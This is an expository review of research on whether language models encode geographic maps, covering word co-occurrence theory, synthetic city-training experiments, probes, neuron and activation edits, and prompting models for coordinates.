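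The model must have combined many separate distances with what it already knew about the known cities, which is hard to explain by country markers alone. But all five hidden cities are famous, and GPT-3.5's training text probably included many distances from Paris, so the model could have matched the distances to a remembered list. It also did much worse on distances to cities less than 2,000 km away. The researchers attribute this to the model's difficulty with outputting distances shorter than any in its training data, but a model that had placed the code on a map should have been able to calculate them. Using hidden points in the open ocean or thinly populated countryside would strengthen the test, since no remembered list of distances would fit them.

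Researchers can control the associations completely by training a model from scratch. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, generated all the training data from 5,075 city coordinates using seven geometric tasks. Different tasks produced different internal geometries, but models trained on several tasks developed similar ones, even when they had no task in common. Park then added new cities through further training. Some tasks damaged the model's ability to fit the new cities into the existing geometry, although a model with a single shared map should be able to place a new city from any task that reveals its position. So a model can have an orderly internal layout of known places without reliably extending it to new ones, and testing a probe only on the original cities would not reveal this.

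Such models show what next-token training can produce, but they don't establish what it produced in Llama-2. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest tracking the activations of ordinary models during training to see whether separate place markers come together into a coherent geometry. The Pythia models are well suited to this because EleutherAI published checkpoints from many stages of training. If probes could recover the order of places within held-out countries only after the models could sort places by country, that would suggest that the country labels came first and the map developed from them.

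## Why word statistics produce map-like geometry

Static word vectors contain much of the geography that probes find in Llama-2, although they are learned only from which words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues explain why in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (ICML 2026). They assume that how often two place names occur together, adjusted for how common each name is, depends only on the distance between the places. From this they derive the vectors a word embedding model will learn and show that a linear formula can turn those vectors into coordinates.

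### From counts to vectors

Let Pᵢ be the probability of word i in a text and Pᵢⱼ the probability that words i and j occur close together. Karkada and colleagues counted pairs up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia and gave closer pairs more weight. If two words were independent, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M has a row and a column for every word, and each entry measures how far a pair departs from independence:

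Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)]

M is close to pointwise mutual information (PMI) calculated with a natural logarithm rather than base 2. Recchia and Louwerse used PMI to rank places. For two names that occur together 1.5 times as often as chance would predict, M is 0.40 and PMI is 0.41. The two measures differ more for extreme pairs. At ten times the chance rate, M is 1.64 and PMI is 2.30. For names that never occur together, M is −2 but PMI is minus infinity, which makes PMI awkward to approximate.

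Word2Vec learns by adjusting its word vectors a little at a time. In 2025, Karkada and three other researchers showed that this training comes close to finding the table of vectors W, with one row per word, that minimises

‖WWᵀ − M‖²

The dot product of two words' vectors should therefore match their entry in M as nearly as possible. The best solution comes from the eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector φ assigns a value to every word in such a way that multiplying by M only rescales the values, by a factor λ called the eigenvalue:

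Mφ = λφ

A word's vector consists of the word's entries in the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvector's eigenvalue. Anyone with the counts can compute these vectors without training a network.

An example with four imaginary towns shows how this can produce a map. Towns A, B, C and D lie along a road, each 100 km from the next. Suppose M is 1 for a town paired with itself and halves with every 100 km, to ½, ¼ and ⅛. Subtracting the average vector first, as principal component analysis does, leaves three components. The table gives each town's value, up to a constant factor.

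| Component | A | B | C | D | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 0.38 |

The first component puts the towns in order along the road. A linear probe that uses only this component places A and D 140 km from the middle of the road and B and C 70 km from it. The true distances are 150 and 50 km, so R² is 0.98. The matrix was built only from the rule that association fades with distance and included no coordinates.

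### Waves on a ring

The values in the table change sign once in the first component, twice in the second and three times in the third, like waves of increasing frequency. Karkada and colleagues proved that the components are exact waves when the places lie evenly spaced on a ring, such as towns around the coast of an island. Let a town's position x run from −1 to 1, where the two ends are the same point. The assumption about text is

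Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ · f(distance between i and j)

for some function f. It follows that M also depends only on distance, so one can write its entries as C(distance).

Multiplying a set of values by M then replaces each town's value with a weighted sum of the values around it, much like blurring a picture. If the values form a wave, the blurred version is the same wave with a different height:

Σ C(|s|) · cos(k(x + s)) = [Σ C(|s|) · cos(ks)] · cos(kx)

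The sums run over every separation s between towns, and k sets the frequency of the wave. The sine terms cancel because towns at equal distances on either side have equal weight. The expression in brackets has the same value for every town, so the wave is an eigenvector and that value is its eigenvalue. Blurring changes a slow wave little because neighbouring towns have similar values, but it flattens a fast wave because the crests and troughs largely cancel. If association fades smoothly with distance, the slowest waves have the largest eigenvalues and come first.

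Only whole numbers of waves fit around a ring, so k = πn for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Up to a common factor, each town's vector is

(a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx, a₂ cos 2πx, a₂ sin 2πx, …)

To find the amplitudes a₁, a₂ and so on, one needs a particular C. Suppose association decays exponentially, as e^(−distance/σ), and one adds up the contributions from both directions around the ring. With many towns,

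aₙ = √[ 2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²) ]

The constant σ sets how far association extends. The table uses σ = 1, half the length of the ring, and also lists the share of the vectors' total variance that each pair of waves explains.

| Waves around the ring (n) | Amplitude | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.43 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.22 | 16% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 7% |

The first pair alone, (a₁ cos πx, a₁ sin πx), traces a circle with the towns in their true order. The later pairs bend this circle out of its plane. The months of the year also form a ring, and Karkada and colleagues found the same shape for them in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Places along a line with two ends also produce waves, slowest first, but the waves no longer have to complete a whole number of cycles. In the same models, the years from 1700 to 2020 form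 an open curve of this kind.

### How a linear probe rebuilds coordinates

A linear probe computes a weighted sum, and adding up waves with the right weights can produce almost any curve, including a straight line. On the ring,

x = (2/π) · [sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …]

The first sine wave accounts for 61% of the variance in position and the first three for 83%. Much of the remaining error lies near the point where x jumps from 1 to −1, as longitude does in the Pacific. Position on a line with two ends has no such jump, and for σ = 1 the first component alone accounts for 95% of its variance.

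Karkada and colleagues derived a general limit on the error for evenly spaced places in D dimensions. With enough places, the best linear probe on the r leading components satisfies

1 − R² ≤ (6/π²) / [ (r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2 ]

where V is 2 for a line (D = 1) and π for a surface (D = 2). When r is large, the right-hand side shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D). The table gives the approximate number of components that guarantees a given R².

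| R² of at least | Line | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 13 | 145 |
| 0.95 | 25 | 520 |

Halving the unexplained variance takes about twice as many components on a line and about four times as many on a surface. A surface needs more because waves can run across it in many directions. Because R² uses squared errors, halving the typical error in kilometres means cutting the unexplained variance to a quarter. By this bound, that takes about 16 times as many components on a surface.

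These are worst cases, and the bound comes from a world whose edges join up, so it includes the jump where they meet. A probe on real places may need far fewer components, which would fit Gurnee and Tegmark's success with probes on a few principal components of Llama-2. Karkada and colleagues tested the predicted rate on word embeddings for the years 1900 to 2020, and the error on the training years fell as expected. Because years form a line, this did not test the prediction on a two-dimensional surface.

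### The 48 contiguous states

American states are not evenly spaced, so the formulas for rings and lines do not apply to them directly. Karkada and colleagues instead filled in M from distance alone, using

M = 10 · e^(−d/20)

where d is the approximate distance between the centres of two states, in degrees. They then computed the eigenvectors numerically. They picked the constants 10 and 20 by eye and report that the resulting patterns hardly depend on them.

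They compared these patterns with the principal components of three sets of vectors for the 48 states: word embeddings from Wikipedia, the output of a text embedding model, and activations from Gemma 2 2B. In all three, the leading components varied slowly across the map, much as the distance model predicted. For Gemma 2 2B, they first had to set aside the leading component, which distinguished two-token names such as "West Virginia". The patterns match only in general appearance, and the similarities between states also reflected factors other than distance.

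A slowly varying component could also come from regional labels. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, applied the same mathematics to categories such as "animal", "bird" and "fish". They assumed that words are less strongly associated the more steps apart they are in a tree of concepts, and proved that the leading components then separate the broadest branches, such as plants from animals, and later ones separate finer branches. They found this order in word embeddings and in the vectors that a Gemma model uses to score possible next tokens.

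Countries and regions also form a tree. Suppose a border runs between towns B and C, and regardless of distance, M is ½ for two towns in the same country and ¼ for two in different countries. The leading component becomes 1, 1, −1, −1, with the same eigenvalue as before. A probe that uses only this component gives A and B the same position, yet its R² is 0.80. On a coloured map of 48 states, steps like these between regions could look much like a slow wave from east to west.

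### How closely real text follows distance

The assumption that only distance matters is a strong one. Karkada and colleagues show that it describes months and years well in Wikipedia, but the evidence for places is more mixed. *Extracting and Analyzing Semantic Relatedness between Cities Using News Articles* (2018) fitted a gravity model to the number of articles that mention two cities together:

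joint mentions ∝ (mentions of i × mentions of j) / distance^β

This has the form the theory requires, because dividing by the two cities' own mentions leaves a quantity that depends only on distance. But β was only about 0.2, so a tenfold increase in distance reduces joint mentions by just about 37%. The study left out pairs that never appeared together, which may hide part of the decline. The 2018 review *Geo-Text Data and Data-Driven Geospatial Semantics* adds that the effect of distance varies by news topic. Two distant financial centres, for instance, may appear together often in business articles but rarely elsewhere.

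In Wikipedia, the effect of distance seems clearer. *Onomastics 2.0* (2013) compared cities by the words that occur with their names and found that similarity tracked geographic distance closely. However, it grouped city pairs by similarity and averaged the distances in each group, which hides how much individual pairs vary.

The night sky gives a more detailed test of how much the kind of text matters. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found the positions of stars and constellations on a sphere in several models' activations and asked whether co-occurrence could explain this. To find out, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) extended the theory to spheres in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*. On a sphere, patterns called spherical harmonics replace waves. The three that vary most slowly are the coordinates x, y and z, so the three leading components should form a globe. The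 next five vary faster, and the seven after those vary faster still.

Storan and colleagues reanalysed Berdnikov and Liokumovich's activations and found this order in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters, the first four components mainly matched the slowest group and the next four the second. One extra component appeared at the start because the model also separated stars from constellations.

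They then looked for the same pattern in text, using the four of 24 astronomy books in which objects close together in the sky also tended to be mentioned close together. These four guides contain only 131,000 tokens, but their word statistics were enough to recover the rough positions of 39 objects. The average cosine between recovered and true directions was 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions and 0.92 for Mistral's activations. A Wikipedia sample 130 times as long showed no relation to sky position, because the names mostly had other meanings there.

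Storan and colleagues selected the books for having the right statistics, so some agreement was likely. The result still shows that a small amount of the right text can contain a rough sky map that a much larger general collection lacks. In their simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would be enough to match Mistral's accuracy, and a large model may well have been trained on that much.

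### Removing every sentence that links two months

The geometry can survive even when the data on how often the names occur together is deleted. Karkada and colleagues showed this with the months, leaving out "May" because it is also a verb. They set M to zero for every pair of months, as if "January" and "February" occurred together no more often than chance, and left the rest of the 25,000-word matrix unchanged. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers, and the months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between the months' vectors also came close to the deleted values.

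Information about the order of the months survives because many other words vary with the seasons. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite, so the order can be recovered from the words that occur with each month. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore it, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, because their use is not seasonal.

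The time of year affects so many words that it produces very large eigenvalues, which grow with the size of the vocabulary. Setting 144 of the 625 million entries in the matrix M to zero therefore barely changes the leading eigenvectors. The word vectors must have fairly few dimensions for this to work, because vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce M exactly would also reproduce the zeros.

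Karkada and colleagues argue that the same holds for geography, although they ran the deletion only on months. Even if no sentence named both Oslo and Bergen, each city would still occur with "fjord" and "Norwegian". This fits Barenholtz's finding that words such as "dengue" and "centred" carry information about location. It also means that counting how often two cities appear together can greatly underestimate what text reveals about their positions.

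### Uneven data and the role of context

The exact formulas describe an idealised text, but in real text some events and places get far more attention than their neighbours. The two world wars, for example, produce visible kinks in the curve for historical years because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. A capital city or a disputed border could distort a map in a similar way. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but about half are negative in Wikipedia. Karkada and colleagues extended the proof to cover this case, though their fitted formulas usually get the overall size of the waves wrong while matching the relative sizes and frequencies.

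A larger gap is that the proofs apply only to word embeddings, whereas a language model can use context. When Gemma 2 2B received "May" on its own, the month stayed out of place on the circle in every layer. When "May" followed "The month of the year is", it moved towards its proper position from layer to layer. The theory does not describe this movement, and place names such as "Nice" or "Bloomington" need the same kind of correction.

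Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) argue in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* that co-occurrence alone cannot account for the geometry inside a model. They measured the average attention from each kind of token to every other kind across a large body of text. They combined these averages with the model's lookup table and weights to predict how each token's mean activation changes through the layers. The method worked for models from GPT-2 to Qwen-3-14B and outperformed a version built from co-occurrence counts.

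Their results also suggest why a theory of word embeddings fits language models so well. The average attention between two tokens correlates strongly with how often they occur together. Early in the training of three Pythia models, Adler and colleagues could replace all attention with its averages without making predictions worse. Later in training, the replacement did make predictions worse, as the models came to rely more on the particular text they were processing. The averages are also of limited use for place names, because an average for "ington" combines every town whose name ends that way.

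### Training on a world with known coordinates

Park trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, only on questions computed from the coordinates of real cities, so the geography in the training data is known exactly. The models never received the coordinates themselves, and each city's name was a random code that carried no information about the city. A typical line of training text was "dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769". The table describes the seven tasks and how city activations were arranged in models that learned only one task.

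| Task | Answer | Arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two cities | Number | Threads |
| Area of a triangle of cities | Number | Arcs |
| Angle formed by three cities | Degrees | Sheet |
| Compass direction between two cities | One of eight | Separate clusters |
| Whether a city lies inside a shape formed by others | True or false | Diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter of a shape | Number | Often a sheet |
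| Whether two lines between cities cross | True or false | Not learned |

For every task except the last, a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates with an R² close to 1, even though the arrangements looked very different, so a high probe score is compatible with many internal geometries. The arrangement was nearly fixed after about 15% of training, while the model's answers continued to improve.

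Park measured how much more alike the geometries become with a second task, using a similarity score that runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation. Some pairs of single-task models scored as low as 0.48, but every pair of two-task models scored above 0.84. Models could not learn the line-crossing task on its own, but they could learn it alongside any other task. In a model trained on all seven tasks, the leading principal components showed a recognisable world map without any probe.

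Karkada and colleagues' assumption does not directly explain these maps. Park sampled the cities for each question from the whole list, so nearby cities should appear together no more often than distant ones. Most of the information is in the answers, and little is in which cities are paired. These transformers therefore learned a map from statements about places, as Xia and colleagues' model did.

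To test whether the seven-task model could extend its map, Park added 100 invented cities, collectively named Atlantis, in the Atlantic around 35° north, 35° west. Park then trained the model further on some of its original data mixed with only one kind of question about these cities.

After training on angle questions about Atlantis, the model did clearly better with the new cities on all the tasks. Training on distance questions helped it only with distance questions about Atlantis. Training on distance and a second task together usually gave worse results than training on the better of the two alone. A probe fitted to ordinary cities also misplaced Atlantis by nearly ten times as much when the further training had included distances.

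A model trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so its mid-ocean location was not the cause. A model with about four times as many parameters had the same difficulty with distances. Park suggests that training on distances stores the new cities in parts of the activations that the other tasks do not use, but does not identify the mechanism. These models are also tiny, with six layers, and large language models may behave differently.

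### Word association as a rival to a map or as its source

The co-occurrence theory can be read as showing that the map is not evidence of a world model, since under Li and colleagues' definition a network that only copies structure from its input has not learned one. Nava and Wyart similarly write that the geometry of categories need not reflect a mechanism specific to hierarchies.

On the other reading, the theory explains where the map comes from. The association between place names weakens with distance because people tend to write about neighbouring places together, so word statistics reflect how the world is laid out. If the similarity between two places' vectors depends only on the distance between the places, the vectors preserve the geographic layout, and multidimensional scaling could recover it without any coordinates. Karkada and colleagues lean towards this view and describe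 such structures as a form of perceptual grounding acquired from text alone.

The second reading is more convincing as an account of origins, because a map copied from word counts can still be accurate. But it requires the association between place names to depend on distance, not just on whether the places share a country or region. Barenholtz found that static vectors order places within countries only weakly, which is evidence against a pure distance rule. The theory can partly explain this result. Slow waves hardly vary across a single country, so the order of its towns depends on faster, weaker waves, which noise can easily hide. Strong effects of national borders on what people write would also produce this result.

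Under either reading, it remains unclear how a model uses the geometry. Berdnikov and Liokumovich raise this question about the night sky, because several models can state coordinates far more precisely than the sphere in their activations would allow. If those models get their answers from a more precise source, the sphere's role is unclear.

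## Whether models use the coordinates that probes find

To find out whether a model uses the location information that probes decode, researchers look for parts of the network that respond to location, change them, and see what happens to the output.

### Space neurons in Llama-2

Each MLP in Llama-2-7B contains about 11,000 neurons. A neuron computes a single number from weighted sums of the entries in a token's activation, so its input weights work much like a probe. It then adds its output weights, multiplied by that number, to the activation. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as their location probe. When they projected the activations of place names onto the weights of the closest matches, the results tracked the places' true coordinates for every type of place. They called these neurons "space neurons".

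Nobody trained these neurons to predict coordinates, so Gurnee and Tegmark took their existence as very strong evidence that the model uses spatial features. They also set the output of single neurons to zero while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles, and recorded where its loss rose most. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token, so a rise of 2.1 means this probability fell to about an eighth of its previous value.

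For one space neuron in layer 20, seven of the ten largest rises occurred at codes from the Köppen climate classification, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna. The other three occurred at a month and at digits in temperatures. For another neuron in the same layer, five of the ten occurred at the word "Europe" and two at "Western" and "Southern". One of the "Europe" examples was in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe.

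Both neurons clearly affect predictions about geography, but they could be responding to labels such as "tropical" and "European" instead of positions. One of the "Europe" cases concerned Tenerife, which belongs to Spain but lies off the coast of Morocco, so the neuron supported an answer that depends more on politics than on position. Gurnee and Tegmark also list only the ten largest rises for each neuron and do not compare them with the effects of zeroing other neurons, so the results do not show how much the space neurons matter overall.

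Gurnee and Tegmark steered the model's output in one experiment, but with a neuron that tracks time. They gave the model the title and creator of a song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and set the neuron's activation to different values. This changed the predicted decade for all three works. They report no such test for a space neuron.

### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Chen and colleagues edited locations directly in two small models, GPT-Neo (1.3 billion parameters) and DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion). They fitted probes to city names from 100 countries, using squared error in degrees and great-circle distance. Small neural networks predicted coordinates better than linear probes, especially for GPT-Neo, whereas Gurnee and Tegmark found little difference between the two for Llama-2. Chen and colleagues used older, smaller models and averaged activations over the whole prompt,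 so the difference in results may have several causes.

A trained probe also shows how to change an activation so that it decodes to a different place. If L is the distance between the probe's prediction and a chosen target, each step of the edit is

a ← a − η · ∂L/∂a

where ∂L/∂a is the gradient, the direction in which L grows fastest, and η sets the size of the step. Reversing the sign moves the prediction away from the target.

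Chen and colleagues first measured the effect on a separate classifier they had trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. Moving cities towards their true locations in an earlier layer raised the classifier's accuracy, moving them away lowered it, and adding random noise made no difference. They then moved Tokyo towards Buenos Aires. The classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, but the change was too small to alter its top answer.

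In a more direct test, they edited the last token of each city's name in layer 12 of GPT-Neo and let the model complete a sentence ending "is located in the country of". The table shows the changes after 80 steps. The last column gives the average change in the correct country's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability.

| Edit | Accuracy | Correct country in top five | Logit |
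|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the true location | +0.0018 | +0.0035 | +0.01 |
| Away from the true location | −0.50 | −0.70 | −9.25 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the model uses spatial information to predict the country. They suggest that the improvement was tiny because the model was already close to its limit. But moving cities away from their true locations lowered accuracy by 0.50, to near zero, so the unedited model must have been right only about half the time. Moving cities to their true locations corrected fewer than one in 200 of its mistakes, net of any new ones.

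The large drop is also weak evidence, because edits away from the true location can be far bigger than edits towards it. Suppose a linear probe puts a city 5 degrees from its true latitude, and each step changes the remaining error by 5%. After 80 steps towards the true latitude, the error is 5 × 0.95⁸⁰, or about 0.08 degrees. After 80 steps away, it is 5 × 1.05⁸⁰, or about 248 degrees, which is more than the 180 degrees between the poles, and the edit is about 50 times as large. If the error is measured as great-circle distance, it stops growing at the opposite side of the globe, but that is still a very large move. An edit this large may simply damage the activation. Chen and colleagues report a random-noise control for the classifier but not for the sentence completions, where accuracy collapsed.

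Even a well-controlled edit could not separate coordinates from country membership, because both tests ask for a country. If the activations contained only country markers, an edit that moves the prediction of a probe trained on squared error by Δlat and Δlon would change the marker for each country in proportion to

Δlat · w_lat + Δlon · w_lon

where w_lat and w_lon are that country's weights in the probe, measured from the average place. Buenos Aires is south and west of Tokyo, so the edit would strengthen the markers for Argentina and Brazil and weaken those for Japan, China and South Korea. Chen and colleagues observed the same pattern, so a model with no coordinates could have produced it.

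In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) makes a different objection. Both models were trained only to predict text, so he argues that researchers should judge them by whether they give likely words, not true ones. For most cities the true country is also the most likely word, so applying his standard would probably change Chen and colleagues' result very little.

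### Sparse autoencoders and maps of features

In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) looked for geographic patterns in the activations themselves instead of starting from a probe. Their study, published as a book chapter in 2026, used Mistral-7B and 20,343 populated places in the United Kingdom, Italy and four US states around New York. They gave the model each place's name with its UK country, Italian province or US state, and averaged the activations over all the tokens.

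They measured spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. A standard measure is Moran's I:

I = (n / Σwᵢⱼ) · Σwᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of places, xᵢ is the value at place i, and x̄ is the average. In the simplest version, wᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbouring places and 0 for others. I is positive if neighbours tend to be alike, close to 0 if there is no spatial pattern, and negative if neighbours tend to differ. For four towns along a road, I is 0.40 for the values 2, 1, −1, −2 and −1 for the values 1, −1, 1, −1.

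Across three layers, about 15% of the activation entries (1,841 of 12,288) had a statistically significant Moran's I of at least 0.3. One entry in layer 7 rose steadily from northern to southern Italy, although the prompts named only provinces. It was also high throughout New York State and Northern Ireland, whose names were in the prompts. An entry in layer 15 was high in East Anglia and the East Midlands and low in large cities such as London, Manchester and Philadelphia.

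Single entries are hard to interpret because a network may have to represent more concepts than it has entries, so each entry contributes to several. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate these concepts by rebuilding each activation from a much longer list of features, most of them zero for any one input. De Sabbata and colleagues used

f = TopK(ReLU(W₁a + b₁))

a ≈ W₂f + b₂

where f is a list of 32,768 features, eight times as long as the activation, and TopK keeps only the k largest and sets the rest to zero. If the method works, each feature responds to one concept.

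Some of the features formed recognisable shapes on a map. One covered Wales, which was named in the prompts, and another covered southern Italy, which was not. A third had high values around both Venice and Liverpool. De Sabbata and colleagues considered whether this was because both are historic ports, but the values were not high for Genoa, another historic port. A fourth corresponded to large cities, including New York, London and Milan.

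Only 67 of the 32,768 features showed significant spatial autocorrelation, which De Sabbata and colleagues take as a sign that geographic information is sparse and diffuse. However, 99.53% of the features were zero for every place, so those 67 were more than two-fifths of the roughly 150 in use. The low number in use also suggests that the autoencoder did not work as intended, because keeping only the 2,048 largest features for each place had no effect.

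Moran's I cannot distinguish coordinates from regional labels. If the four towns belong to two regions and have the values 1, 1, −1, −1, Moran's I is 0.33, which is above the threshold of 0.3. The feature for southern Italy looks like such a label, and the model could have inferred it from the province names. De Sabbata and colleagues did not change any features, so their maps do not show whether the model uses those features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) takes a related approach and reports a group of features in Mistral-7B that responds to cities, countries and continents.

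### Swapping the latitudes of two cities

Interventions are more informative about coordinates if the model has to answer with something other than a country. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, tested whether they could change one fact about a city in Llama-2-7B without changing others. They used six attributes, including latitude and longitude, and about 800 cities that the model knew well. To swap Paris's latitude for Tokyo's, for instance, they replaced part of the activation at the last token of "Paris":

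new activation = a − Pa + Pa′

where a is the activation for Paris, a′ is the activation for Tokyo, and P selects the part of an activation that lies along a chosen set of directions. They learned the directions by trial and error on some of the cities, rewarding swaps that changed the target attribute and left the others alone. The table gives results for cities not used in that training.

| Attribute swapped | Answer becomes the other city's | Other attributes stay the same |
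|---|---|---|
| Continent | 69% | 92% |
| Country | 66% | 83% |
| Time zone | 62% | 93% |
| Language | 52% | 86% |
| Latitude | 48% | 91% |
| Longitude | 46% | 93% |

The latitude swap worked about half the time and usually left the other attributes unchanged. This suggests more strongly than Chen and colleagues' edits did that a model can use information about coordinates separately from information about the country. But Huang and colleagues found it difficult to change latitude without also changing longitude. The model may store the two as a unit, although the difficulty could also arise because both have the same kind of numerical answer.

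Directions from linear probes were less selective. They swapped latitude equally often (48%) but left other attributes unchanged only 58% of the time. A probe's directions can therefore affect the latitude a model states while also carrying much other information. Features from a sparse autoencoder rarely disturbed other attributes but changed latitude only 17% of the time.

Another weakness of the experiment as a test of position is that one of its example prompts gives Rio de Janeiro's latitude as 23, without a minus sign, so a model could answer correctly without placing the city in the right hemisphere. *MIB* (2025), a later benchmark that reuses the data, keeps only the country, continent and language attributes.

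*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) tested whether larger edits produce larger changes in the number a model states. The correlation was 0.88 for elevation and 0.84 for a person's year of birth, but only 0.55 for longitude. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* (2024), researchers asked a model whether one place is farther north than another and intervened on its activations as it answered. They conclude that models compare such quantities in linear subspaces, meaning along a small number of directions.

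These results show that activations affect the coordinates a model states or compares. A model could produce the same results without an internal map, because it could store a city's latitude as an isolated fact, as it might store a person's year of birth, and never use it to work out which places are nearby.

### Editing which region a place belongs to

The evidence that models use regional labels is stronger. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains such as Tokyo, Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They found a direction for each "part of" relation and edited a place's activation in every layer. To move Paris from France to Germany, for example, they used

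a ← a + β‖a‖ · (v(Germany) − v(France))

where each v is the direction for belonging to that country, ‖a‖ is the length of the activation and β sets the strength of the edit. They fitted the method on places in Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa.

| Model | Correct region decoded | Edit succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 76% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 65% |
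| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 55% |
| Qwen3 14B | 76% | 55% |

An edit counted as a success if the model then gave the new region a higher probability than the old one. Random edits of the same size almost never succeeded. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate was 0.1% for random edits and 56% for the real ones, averaged over locations and four other subjects such as organisms and professions. The real edits are therefore unlikely to have worked simply by damaging the model's processing. But the criterion is lenient, and the new answer ranked first among all the choices in only 31% of cases.

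An edit that moves a city to another country should change the city's continent only if the two countries are on different continents, and the models partly followed this rule. This is expected if the models store places as a hierarchy of labels, but it doesn't rule out that they also use a map.

Sakata and colleagues also found that information can be easy to decode but have little effect on the output. In Qwen3 14B, they decoded the correct group for 80% of organisms, but their edits succeeded only 12% of the time. The same could be true of coordinates in some models.

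### What an edit would have to change

Interventions have had some success with other kinds of spatial information. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, steering a model along directions such as "left" and "right" changed its answers about where an object was. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) found that copying activations between runs shifted answers to spatial puzzles, but that the spatial information was fragmented and weakly influenced the model's decisions. Beckmann and colleagues decoded latitude and longitude from their Manhattan taxi model with an R² of 0.988, but they say they have not shown that the model uses these coordinates. Their evidence that it uses spatial information comes from a separate mechanism they call a goal compass.

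To show that a language model uses a map of real places, researchers need an edit that changes several answers that depend on position without changing the country. For example, they could edit the activation for Toulouse so that it decodes to the position of Strasbourg, at the other end of France.

| Question | Toulouse | After a move to Strasbourg's position |
|---|---|---|
| Country | France | France |
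| Distance to Paris | 590 km | 400 km |
| Distance to Marseille | 320 km | 610 km |
| Distance to Barcelona | 250 km | 910 km |
| Direction from Paris | South | East |

If a model uses the coordinates that a probe finds, editing a city's coordinates should change the model's answers about distances, directions and nearest neighbours to match the new position. Answers that don't depend on position, such as when the city was founded, should stay the same. A random edit of equal size should not move the city to the new position in the model's answers.

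Moving Toulouse all the way to Strasbourg could also make the model process it as Strasbourg and output the distances it memorized for that city. Smaller moves would help rule this out. If the researcher shifted Toulouse north-east in steps of 50 km, a model with a map should gradually change the distances it gives for Toulouse, even at points with no well-known city, whereas a model with only regional labels should change them in jumps, if at all.

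Williams also proposes comparing edits that make activations match real geography more closely with edits that make them match word statistics more closely. The first kind should help a model's performance more if it relies on real geography, and the second if it relies on word association. Perth would be a useful test case because it is nearer to Jakarta (about 3,010 km) than to Sydney (about 3,290 km), but English text presumably mentions it far more often with Sydney. Chen and colleagues tried only edits based on real geography.

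A negative result would be harder to interpret. The model may recall the distance between two famous cities without computing it from their coordinates, so the questions should use pairs whose distance rarely appears in text. The model may also have copied a city's location to later tokens before the layer that the researcher edits. An edit that has no effect in one layer therefore does not show that the model does not use position.

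## Asking models for coordinates, distances and directions

Researchers can question any model, including the strongest ones, whose weights are private, while probes and interventions require access to the weights. They have asked models for the coordinates of places, for the places at given coordinates, and for the distance or direction between two places.

### Coordinates of named places

In *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?*, Bhandari, Anastasopoulos and Pfoser (2023) asked early open-weight models for the coordinates of 3,527 cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Some prompts were a single unfinished sentence, such as "The geo-coordinates of Kathmandu are". Others began with three completed examples. The table gives the mean error and, in brackets, the share of cities for which the model produced any coordinates.

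| Model | Sentence alone | After three examples |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 13 billion parameters | 2,452 km (18%) | 6,830 km (98%) |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 1,082 km (84%) | 1,634 km (99%) |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 864 km (89%) | 1,069 km (99%) |

With the examples, the models answered almost every time, but their answers were less accurate on average. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that without examples the models mostly gave coordinates for cities whose coordinates were in their training data. The examples led the larger LLaMA to answer for another tenth of the cities. If its errors on the other cities stayed the same, its answers for the added cities were off by about 2,900 km on average.

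The same model's mean error fell to 386 km when the prompt used the wording "The latitude and longitude of", but the model answered for only 31% of cities. Bhandari and colleagues present this result as an 85% improvement on Liétard and colleagues' Word2Vec probe. The comparison favors the language model because the probe had to place every city it was tested on.

In *GPT4GEO* (2023), Roberts, Das and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the coordinates of 160 settlements, from the largest in the world to the smallest. Errors grew as population fell, and the worst was about 4,000 km.

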